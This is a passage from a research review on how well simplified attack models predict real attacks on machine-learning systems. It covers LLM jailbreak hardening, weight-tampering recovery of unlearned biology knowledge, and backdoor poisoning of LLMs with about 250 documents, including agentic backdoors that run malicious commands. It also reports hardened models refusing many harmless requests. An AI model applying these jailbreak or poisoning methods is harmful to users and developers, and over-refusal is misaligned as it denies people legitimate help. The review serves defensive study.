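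This pattern makes sense if the simulated attacker stays too close to the original wording. A reworded request can have few words in common with the original, so a model trained on small changes to the original's embeddings never sees anything like it. In *MIXAT*, embedding changes on top of rewording produced the inputs least similar to the original request. These inputs were also more like GCG's attacks, although GCG works quite differently from rewording.

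Training on the two kinds of attack separately also helped, but less than combining them. At least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests to Zephyr after separate training and 15% after combined training. For Llama 3, the figures were 37.5% and 25%. These differences amount to only three requests for Zephyr and five for Llama 3.

Updating the attacks as the model changed also mattered. When *MIXAT* prepared all its training attacks in advance against the original model, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests to Llama 3, more than twice the rate with attacks updated during training.

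The combined method still needed expensive GCG examples to defend against GCG. Making 10% of the training examples GCG attacks lowered the overall attack success rate from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr and from 25% to 15% on Llama 3. It also raised the estimated cost of training Zephyr on the same hardware from about \$11 to \$80, still less than the \$192 estimated for R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks alone. A defender can therefore train mostly on the cheap, unrealistic attacks and spend the rest of the budget on attacks that this training doesn't stop.

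These defences made the models refuse many harmless requests. *MIXAT* measured this with XSTest, a set of 250 such requests, many of which sound dangerous. The original models answered at least 98% of them, but after continuous hardening they answered only between 42% and 52.4%. With the combined method, Zephyr answered 74% and Llama 3 only 40%. Some of the robustness in these results may therefore come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request. The MMLU scores of the continuously hardened models fell by less than three points, so testing only on MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

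### Changes to deeper layers

In latent adversarial training, the simulated attacker changes the activations in later layers instead of the embeddings. These layers represent more abstract features of the text. If $h$ is the first part of the model and $g$ the rest, the attacker turns $g(h(x))$ into $g(h(x)+\delta)$. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses gradients to find a $\delta$ with a bounded L2 norm that will push the model toward a particular harmful answer.

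Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue that ordinary hardening struggles with failures that differ from the attacks used in training. Different inputs might cause similar changes in the activations, so training on those changes could protect against attacks that nobody has thought of. Casper and colleagues used this method to defend against classes of attack that they left out of training. Without examples of the trigger, they also used it to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger activates.

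*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the same advantage, that the method can expose a weakness without an input that triggers it. But the simulated attacker is even less realistic, because a set of activations may not correspond to any embeddings, let alone any text.

*MIXAT*'s results for latent training depend heavily on who did the training. When it tested a Llama 3 model released by the method's developers, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests, and the model answered 63.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Continuous hardening achieved a much worse combination on Llama 3. *MIXAT* also trained its own version with the published code, and the success rate was 67.5%. On Zephyr, one version remained almost as vulnerable as the original, with a success rate of 97.5%. Another lowered the rate to 52.5%, but its MMLU score fell from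 56.2% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing.

They describe the method as hard to tune, and because they were comparing it with their own, they had less reason to search for its best settings. The released model shows what the method can do on one system, but its success may not be easy to repeat.

### Short attacks as stand-ins for long ones

A simplified attacker can also use real text but add fewer tokens. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* predicts from theory that error depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M$ is the length of the attack. To test this, it trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG attacks that added between 5 and 50 tokens, then attacked them with up to 120 added tokens.

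Training on 20-token attacks cut the success rate of attacks of every tested length by at least 30% in all experiments. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token attacks. The training made the models less useful, but their answers still won about half or more of the comparisons with answers from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

For GCG itself, the success rate rose with the predicted ratio in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This supports the practical claim that training on short attacks can prepare a model for longer ones of the same kind. It doesn't confirm the square root in the formula, because a ratio without it would also rise with longer test attacks and fall with longer training attacks.

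The prediction was less reliable for other attacks that add text. On Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.72 for GCQ, 0.58 for BEAST and −0.24 for AmpleGCG. On Llama 3 8B, it was 0.76 for GCG but close to zero for GCQ. Some of these correlations are low because training often reduced AmpleGCG's success to nearly zero at every length, which left little variation to predict. That can't explain all of the low correlations, since some other attacks still succeeded fairly often.

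The results were different for attacks that don't add a suffix. Longer training attacks make the simplified attacker stronger, but this didn't help against PAIR. Training with 20 tokens reduced PAIR's success on Vicuna-7B from 84% to 42%, while training with 50 tokens reduced it only to 55%. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success was lowest, at 17%, after training with only 10 tokens.

### Cheap tests that predict expensive ones

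Simplified attacks have uses besides hardening models. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested whether an attack that needs little compute can predict how a model will do against attacks that need much more. They ran six text attacks on 33 small open models with 300 harmful requests. Each request produced 727 different prompts, for more than seven million attempts in total across the models. They counted a request as a failure of the model if any of its prompts worked.

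They compared three cheap tests with this combined attack:

- The direct test sends the harmful request unmodified.
- The prefilling test also sets the first words of the model's answer, which some commercial services allow.
- The embedding test changes the request's vectors by gradient descent.

On one graphics processor, the six attacks together took an average of 1,731 seconds per request. The embedding test took about 5 seconds, and the other two took about 1 second each.

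Direct requests, the test with no attack, best predicted how the models ranked under the combined attack. Across six model families, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. But direct requests succeeded less than 5% of the time, except against models that the combined attack broke almost every time.

A rare failure can still help rank models if it's rarer in safer ones, but measuring it takes many requests. If a model answers 1% of harmful requests, there is a 60% chance of seeing no failures in 50 requests and a 5% chance in 300. Beyer and colleagues found that direct requests became the best test for ranking models at about 50 requests, while the embedding test did better with fewer.

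Direct requests were much worse at predicting the actual success rate. Their linear correlation with the combined attack was only 0.62 among variants of Llama 3 8B, because several models with different degrees of robustness all scored close to zero. The best linear correlation in the study was 0.87, and the embedding and prefilling tests generally gave the better linear fits. A developer could use direct requests to choose between two models, but an embedding test would be better for estimating how often attacks succeed.

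Beyer and colleagues also tested the proxies on a single Llama 3 model at different stages of hardening with circuit breakers, a method that redirects the activations that harmful requests produce. All three proxies tracked training progress fairly well, so a developer could use them to decide when to stop training and run the more compute-intensive attacks only on the final model.

### When plain requests stop being informative

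The direct test models a realistic attacker, since anyone can send a plain request, but a very weak one. It may work because most of the models differ in how readily they refuse harmful requests in general, which would affect both direct requests and jailbreaks.

If so, the test should become less reliable when developers train specifically against direct requests. *MIXAT* allows a rough check because it tested direct requests on all its models. Across ten versions of Zephyr, its results give a rank correlation of 0.79 between the success rate of direct requests and the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. Across eleven versions of Llama 3 8B, the correlation is 0.71. Both are in the same direction as Beyer and colleagues' result, although *MIXAT* used only 40 requests, fewer than the direct test needs.

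The largest error concerns continuous hardening. The Llama 3 models with continuous hardening and with *MIXAT*'s combined training both refused every direct request. But for 82.5% of requests to the continuously hardened model and 25% of requests to the *MIXAT* model, at least one attack succeeded. Continuous hardening trains a model on plain harmful requests with small changes to their embeddings, so it should do well on a test that uses plain requests. As with small pixel changes, Goodhart's law applies, and a simple test is most reliable for models that nobody has optimized to pass it.

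### Tampering with the weights

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, gave the simplified attacker even more power by letting it alter the model's weights. Anyone with the right hardware can do this to a model whose weights are public. When users can reach a model only through a chat window, altering its weights is a stand-in for text attacks that nobody has discovered yet, much as engineers test buildings with heavier loads than they expect them to carry.

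Most of the experiments concern unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Che and colleagues used eight methods to remove hazardous biological knowledge from Llama 3 8B, and saved the model at eight stages of each training run. Adding one published model gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, of which five used text and six changed the embeddings, activations or weights. Fine-tuning attacks, which briefly retrain the model, were the most effective.

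The table shows the accuracy of some of these models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would give about 25%.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
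| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Under text attacks, representation rerouting seemed to have removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering easily recovered most of it. Tamper attack resistance was the most robust method, though it damaged the model so badly that the model had difficulty producing fluent text.

For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five text attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models, so a developer could use it as a cautious estimate of what text attacks might achieve. It isn't a proven upper bound, because a short run of fine-tuning explores only a small part of the possible changes to the weights. The estimate can also be far higher than what text attacks achieve. For representation rerouting, fine-tuning recovered about forty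 points of accuracy, while the best text attack recovered two.

### Which tampering attacks predict text attacks

The strongest tampering attacks weren't the best predictors of differences between models. Changes to embeddings or activations, pruning (deleting some of the weights), and fine-tuning on harmless text all correlated with the success of text attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a better cautious estimate.

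Che and colleagues also analysed how the success of the 11 attacks varied together across the 65 models. Three principal components, which are combined scores calculated from all the attacks, explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses, explaining that much would have taken many more components. But the models all come from Llama 3 8B, and most are earlier or later stages of the same training run, so the attacks' success may have varied together partly because the models are similar.

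The text attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, more strongly than most tampering attacks correlated with them. Text attacks are therefore the better predictors of the average text attack, and adding tampering attacks did not consistently improve the predictions. But with four attacks as predictors, including tampering attacks among them raised the correlation with the most successful text attack from 0.77 to 0.83.

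### Two attacks that most of the researchers couldn't see

The success of ordinary text attacks is fairly easy to predict, because they resemble one another and researchers know them well. The UK AI Security Institute provided a harder test, an attack it kept secret from the paper's authors outside the institute. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated with this attack's success on the 65 models, but less strongly. The stronger fine-tuning attacks were at least as successful as the secret attack on 60 models, so the cautious estimate they gave was too low for the other five.

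The predictions didn't extend well to a different set of questions. Che and colleagues took scores from the institute's own test of biological knowledge and removed the part that the original test predicted. Tampering attacks were only weakly related to what remained, except for pruning and harmless fine-tuning. An attack model that passes a check against a new attack can therefore still do poorly on a new task.

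The second hidden attack was Cascade, a commercial product from Haize Labs that attacks over several turns of conversation. Che and colleagues tried it on nine published versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with everything. The tampering attacks' success correlated with Cascade's, even though they used only a single turn. But it didn't generally exceed Cascade's, so here the tampering attacks failed as a cautious estimate of Cascade's success.

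The results for ordinary jailbreaks on these nine models were mixed. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks on every model except the one trained to comply. But Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success rates of tampering and text attacks. Three components explained 96% of the variation in success, more than for the unlearned models, but with only nine models, a few components will explain much of the variation in almost any data.

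### Larger models and more persistent attackers

The evidence for using internal attacks in training now includes models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where continuous hardening had the same weakness as in smaller models. The evidence for using them as predictors comes from much smaller models. Beyer and colleagues say their results need checking on other attacks and model sizes, and Che and colleagues caution that models other than Llama 3 8B may behave differently. A larger model might follow a reworded request that a small one would misunderstand, which would change how well plain requests or embedding attacks predict the outcome.

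In most of these tests, the target was also a simulated attacker. The 0.94 reported by Beyer and colleagues measures agreement with six automated attacks at fixed settings, with software judging whether each answer was harmful. A person who studies one defence and changes tactics after each failure is a different target, and Cascade's success suggests that a longer conversation also matters.

Even the automated targets may understate the risk, because most tests record only one answer to each prompt. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. When *MIXAT* sampled ten answers to each request and increased the randomness, the average success rate hardly changed, but the chance of at least one harmful answer rose. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) sampled many continuations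 of different fixed openings to a model's answer. They found risky continuations behind answers that appeared safe. They also found that the strongest attack before a defence reacted was not necessarily the strongest afterwards. A simplified test chosen because it predicts attacks on undefended models therefore needs to be checked again with the defence in place.

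## Attacks on training data and privacy: testing one assumption at a time

When a simplified attack model makes a wrong prediction, it can be hard to tell which assumption is responsible. In the Windows malware experiment, PGD's changes were both less realistic and much smaller than AIMED's, and either difference could explain why training on PGD's changes failed. Changing one assumption at a time avoids this problem. If the result stays the same, the assumption was negligible in Musgrave's sense, at least under the test conditions.

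### A percentage or a number of documents

In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in a model's training data, often to create a backdoor (another name for the trojans described earlier) with a trigger such as an unusual phrase.

Research on poisoning language models has usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so the same percentage means more documents. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

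Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

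At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, but 100 were too few. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents all ended above 200.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

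$$\frac{420{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0035\%$$

The same calculation for the other models shows how quickly the share falls. The last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
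| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Anyone who took 0.1% as the requirement would overestimate the attacker's work by a factor of about 29 for the smallest model and 620 for the largest.

### Separating model size from data size

The comparison across sizes varies both model size and the amount of clean text, because the larger models trained on more of it. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by the extra text. Runs with half and double the usual amount of data partly separate these effects, but they cover only a fourfold range.

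Their fine-tuning experiment is a better test of data size alone. They trained one existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, varied only model size. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a malicious command. With one kind of trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Larger models were easier to poison when the data stayed the same,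 so the near-constant number could result from two effects that roughly cancel out.

### How far the result extends

The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison on their largest model, using a different trigger that was harder to teach. The success rate fell from 20.0% with 0.1% of the data poisoned to 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Those 2,500 documents are ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, but they were much shorter and contained only about 500,000 tokens in total, so document counts are a poor way to compare the two studies. Because the total amount of training data stayed fixed, the number and percentage of poisoned documents fell together, and it is unclear from this test which one mattered. Hu and colleagues did only one training run for each of these smaller amounts.

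Souly and colleagues left open whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor survived such training, even at the lowest rate.

A fine-tuning experiment in *SilentCall* (2026) supports specifying the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the training data. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and backdoors commonly succeeded from about 1,000. The percentage of poisoned examples didn't predict success. The amount of clean data varied only about fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiment.

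Clean data can also make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of that model instructed to answer in German. The prompt for each list included the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists from a copy without the instruction, using prompts that didn't mention Michael, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that included the name. More training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect.

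Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task, continuing a list, with the trigger. The model can't tell which of the two goes with German, and training favours the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simplified version with one weight for each,

$$\text{poisoned: } w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}} = 1, \qquad \text{clean: } w_{\text{task}} = 0$$

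The first equation has many solutions, but the two together require $w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$.

In this experiment, the number of poisoned examples stayed the same while their share fell from 100% to 5%, yet the backdoor became stronger. If its strength depended only on the share, it should have weakened, and if it depended only on the number, it should not have changed. The type of clean data also matters, since unrelated instructions did not produce the effect on their own. Souly and colleagues, in their own fine-tuning experiment, paired every poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that had no trigger. This meant the model always had a contrast to learn from, which may be why adding more ordinary data made little difference.

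For some attacks, the percentage of training data that is poisoned is probably the right measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies poison that degrades a model's general performance, without a trigger. It finds that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power law in the poisoned share. The fixed-percentage assumption may therefore be reasonable for attacks of this kind but misleading for backdoor attacks.

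The number of poisoned documents in the training data also understates the attacker's effort, because most planted text never gets there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the training set would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. The paper describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

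### Federated learning under production conditions

Federated learning trains one model on many devices without collecting their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the changes, and the server combines them, usually by averaging. Google's Gboard keyboard learns to predict the next word this way. An attacker who controls some clients can return changes that make the shared model worse.

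In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the assumptions in earlier research with what they considered practical for systems that run on phones.

| Assumption | Earlier research | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| Total clients | 50 to 100 | Thousands to billions |
| Clients used in each round | All | A small fraction |
| Compromised clients, if the attacker changes only their data | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% |
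| Compromised clients, if the attacker controls what they send | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% |

Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone bought for an attack costs about \$25, so the phones would cost more than \$6 billion in total. They add that someone with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing login details.

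They then simulated attacks on three public datasets, because real federated data is private. Earlier papers had claimed that a single compromised client could stop a model from learning if the server used plain averaging. But on CIFAR-10, attackers who changed the data on 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy only from 86.6% to 85.1%, and attackers who controlled what 0.01% of clients sent reduced it to 82.9%. On a dataset of shopping records, the first attack reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3% and the second to 76.4%. This nine-point loss is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that plain averaging is highly robust. For the third dataset, of handwritten characters, the paper gives conflicting figures.

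The conclusion became much more convincing when the server used a simple defence, shrinking any unusually large change to a fixed maximum size. The loss was then at most about one point at these realistic percentages, and more complicated defences did no better.

Shejwalkar and colleagues replaced several assumptions together, then varied some separately to see which mattered. The percentage of compromised clients made a large difference. At 10%, attacks could be effective even against the simple defence. The number of clients in each round mattered only when the attacker controlled what clients sent and the server used plain averaging, because one extreme change could then ruin the model.

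That exception matters for plain averaging, because the simulations used only 25 to 50 clients per round and production systems can use up to 5,000. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one is

$$1 - 0.9999^{50} \approx 0.5\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.9999^{5000} \approx 39\%$$

With the larger rounds, the server would receive a malicious change every two or three rounds. The simulation therefore favoured plain averaging more than a large production system would. Shejwalkar and colleagues also measured the best accuracy the model reached during training, so a model could still score well if an attack ruined it late in training.

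The study covers only attacks that make the model worse overall. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple mislabelled data can still insert a backdoor into a federated model despite the best defences, so a low risk of general damage doesn't imply a low risk of backdoors. A later attack, Neurotoxin (2022), made such backdoors last longer after the attacker stops taking part.

The estimate of the attacker's costs also assumes that the service can keep out fake clients. In 2022 Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong proposed an attack that uses fake clients instead of hacked phones, and found that it could significantly reduce the model's accuracy even when the server limited the size of each change. The low percentages are therefore realistic only for services that can verify their clients.

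### The worst-case attacker in differential privacy

A trained model can reveal information about the data it learned from, such as whether a particular patient's record was included. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this leakage. It requires that adding or removing one person's record should hardly change the probability of any result. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, a training procedure $M$ must satisfy

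$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of possible results $S$. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the stronger the privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. If $\varepsilon = 4$, a result can be up to $e^4 \approx 55$ times as likely with the record as without it. If $\varepsilon = 0.31$, it can be at most 1.36 times as likely.

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD. At each step, it limits how much any one example can influence the model, then adds random noise. The proof covers an attacker who chooses all the training data, sees the model after every step, and can replace the update computed from one example with any other update of the permitted size. Few real attackers can do any of this, so researchers hoped actual leakage was much lower than the guarantee allows.

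*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song et al., 2021) tested this with a guessing game. The attacker picks two datasets that differ in one example. The trainer secretly chooses one and trains a model on it, and the attacker guesses which one was used. Repeating the game about 1,000 times gives a lower bound on the leakage. The paper tested six attackers, from the most realistic to the full worst case.

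| Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Answers of the finished model | Nothing, the extra example is random |
| Static poison | Finished model | One malicious example |
| Intermediate | Model after every step | The same malicious example throughout |
| Adaptive | Model after every step | A new malicious example at each step |
| Gradient | Model after every step | The update itself |
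| Dataset | Model after every step | The update and all other training data |

For a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 4$, the measured leakage was 0.31 for the API attacker on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 for the full worst-case attacker. The guarantee is therefore almost exact for the worst-case attacker, and a better proof could lower it only by assuming a less capable one. Reaching 3.6 required an absurd case that the guarantee still covers. Nasr and colleagues built a dataset that the untrained model already classified perfectly and set the learning rate to zero, so the model learned nothing.

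The intermediate attacks show which abilities matter. A malicious example leaked more than a random one, but seeing the model after every training step added only a little. Controlling the update directly consistently leaked more than supplying malicious examples. The paper calls the further gain from choosing the dataset significant in one place and marginal in another. In a better audit from 2023, Nasr and other researchers measured leakage close to the guaranteed limit on ordinary datasets, as long as the attacker saw every update, so a worst-case dataset is not needed to get that close.

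Much of the gap between 4 and 0.31 comes from the small number of trials, so the figure of 0.31 doesn't mean that the API attacker learned almost nothing. The attacker correctly detected the extra example in 1.7% of cases and falsely reported it in 0.2%. Without allowing for chance, the ratio of these rates, 8.5, corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.1. But the rates amount to only about 17 and 2 cases in 1,000, and allowing for chance reduces the bound to 0.31.

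Better attacks have narrowed the gap further. In 2024 Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro audited models with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$, using an attacker who saw only the finished model's answers. They chose the worst possible starting parameters for the model, which the guarantee allows, and measured leakage of 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. Limited access alone therefore doesn't keep leakage low, though most attackers can't choose how training starts.

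Audits also take less computation now. In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to get a lower bound from a single training run by randomly including or leaving out many test examples at once. Nasr and colleagues' API experiments had taken 3,000 GPU hours.

### Which way the errors ran

The assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data made backdoors in large language models look harder to plant than they are, and the error grew with the amount of data. Research on federated learning usually assumed that attackers control a larger share of the training process than they do in production, which made general damage look more likely than it is. More realistic assumptions therefore don't change the estimated danger in a predictable direction.

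The worst-case attacker in differential privacy also overstates the leakage to most real attackers, but this does less harm because the guarantee is meant as an upper bound. It still holds for every weaker attacker, since the worst case includes everything a weaker attacker can do. However, it requires extra noise, which makes the model less accurate. Overestimating the attacker in federated learning can also add computation, because some of the complicated defences need an amount that grows with the square of the number of clients in a round. Underestimating the attacker is more dangerous for a defender who needs an upper bound. For example, a developer who believed that poisoning takes 0.1% of the training data might not look for 250 poisoned documents.

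Testing one assumption at a time can also miss assumptions that matter only in combination. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, seeing every intermediate model was of little use until the attacker could also change the malicious example at each step. Testing combinations takes many more experiments. With six yes-or-no assumptions, testing each one separately takes seven experiments, including every pair takes 22, and covering every combination takes 64.

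## Adaptive attackers, recorded attacks and practitioner surveys

Most of the experiments so far check a simplified attack against another attack that researchers chose in advance, whereas real attackers choose their own. Adaptive testing of a finished defence finds failures that fixed attacks miss, but it doesn't show whether anyone outside a laboratory would make the effort to attack that way. Incident records show what attackers have chosen to do, but only in cases that someone noticed. Surveys of practitioners show how much access and data real systems expose, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

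### Image and language-model defences

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine new defences for image classifiers. Seven depended on gradient masking, the failure that Tramèr and Boneh later encountered with handwritten digits. Attacks adapted to these seven broke six completely and one partly. Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their evaluations, but in 2020 Tramèr and three colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them this way.

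In work published in 2025, adaptive attacks and human testers similarly got past many language model defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

### Three defences for a Go program

Adversarial attacks also work in the board game Go, which should be easier to defend. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, but it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo evaluates such rings incorrectly and doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring from capture.

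In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this cyclic attack. They considered Go a favourable case for defence because an attacker can make only legal moves and a program doesn't have to play worse to be harder to exploit. Their attacker could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but couldn't access its weights or gradients. For each defence, they trained new attackers by playing them against a frozen copy of the defended program.

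KataGo also searches ahead before each move, and more search, measured in visits, can reveal the trap in time. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

KataGo's developer had supplied the first defence. Since December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) has started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The original attacker never beat the defended program. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the defended program, its win rate rose to 92% with only a slight change of strategy. The extra training took 8% of the compute used for the defence.

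Another attacker, which started from an earlier stage of training, found a weakness that does not involve rings. It sets up positions in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. To recover, KataGo would have to recapture a stone, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule excludes.

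The second defence had nine rounds. In each, the defender trained until it could beat the latest attacker, then the attacker trained against the new defender. With 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness, because a ring can be too large for a local calculation.

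The table shows how often new attackers beat each defence.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
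| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped new attacks, but the arms race made them harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits and almost none at 4,096, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visit counts. Convolution can't be the sole cause of the vulnerability, because the vision transformer was vulnerable too. It lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

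Every attack in these experiments was a legal game of Go, so unrealistic training examples can't explain the failures. The defended programs had learned to handle the particular rings they had seen but still lost to slightly different ones, which a human player would find no harder. The PDF detectors hardened on EvadeML had a similar problem.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work. Producing that collection is difficult because training the attackers in the arms race took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. To reduce the compute needed, they suggest, among other things, latent adversarial training, which attacks a network's activations. An unrealistic attack might therefore help in Go, as one did with PDF files, but nobody had tested this in Go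 when they suggested it.

### What phishing pages looked like

A Go attacker who can play thousands of practice games against a frozen copy has more time and access than most criminals. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the logs of a commercial phishing detector for signs of such sophisticated methods. Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords, and this detector used several image classifiers to recognise copied logos and login forms.

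In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent human analysts those it was uncertain about. Among the 40 most imitated websites there were 9,174 uncertain cases. Two of the researchers went through about half of them, until they had found 100 pages that someone might have designed to confuse the detector. The most common methods were:

- changing the style of the company's name (25 pages)
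- blurring the logo (23)
- cropping (20)
- leaving out the company's name (16)
- leaving out the logo (13)

Some pages combined several methods. Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing that looked like the output of a gradient attack, though they note that only the attacker could say for certain how a page was made. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

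A limit on pixel changes would exclude much of what these attackers did, because cropping or blurring a logo can alter many pixels by large amounts.

The sample also omits any page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, because analysts received only the pages that left it uncertain. A gradient attack that continued until the detector was confident would produce such pages. The logs show that simple tricks are common and somewhat effective, but they are weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent.

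Other records contain few cases. In August 2022, a search for "adversarial machine learning" among more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database returned six results. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) discusses four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Security researchers or company testers carried out three of them. The fourth was a fraud against China's tax system, in which two people used high-definition photographs, a deepfake app and a modified phone that bypassed its own camera to get past a face recognition check, then issued fake invoices through a shell company. They could try as often as they liked, and Eykholt and colleagues describe their method as closer to brute force than to an optimized attack.

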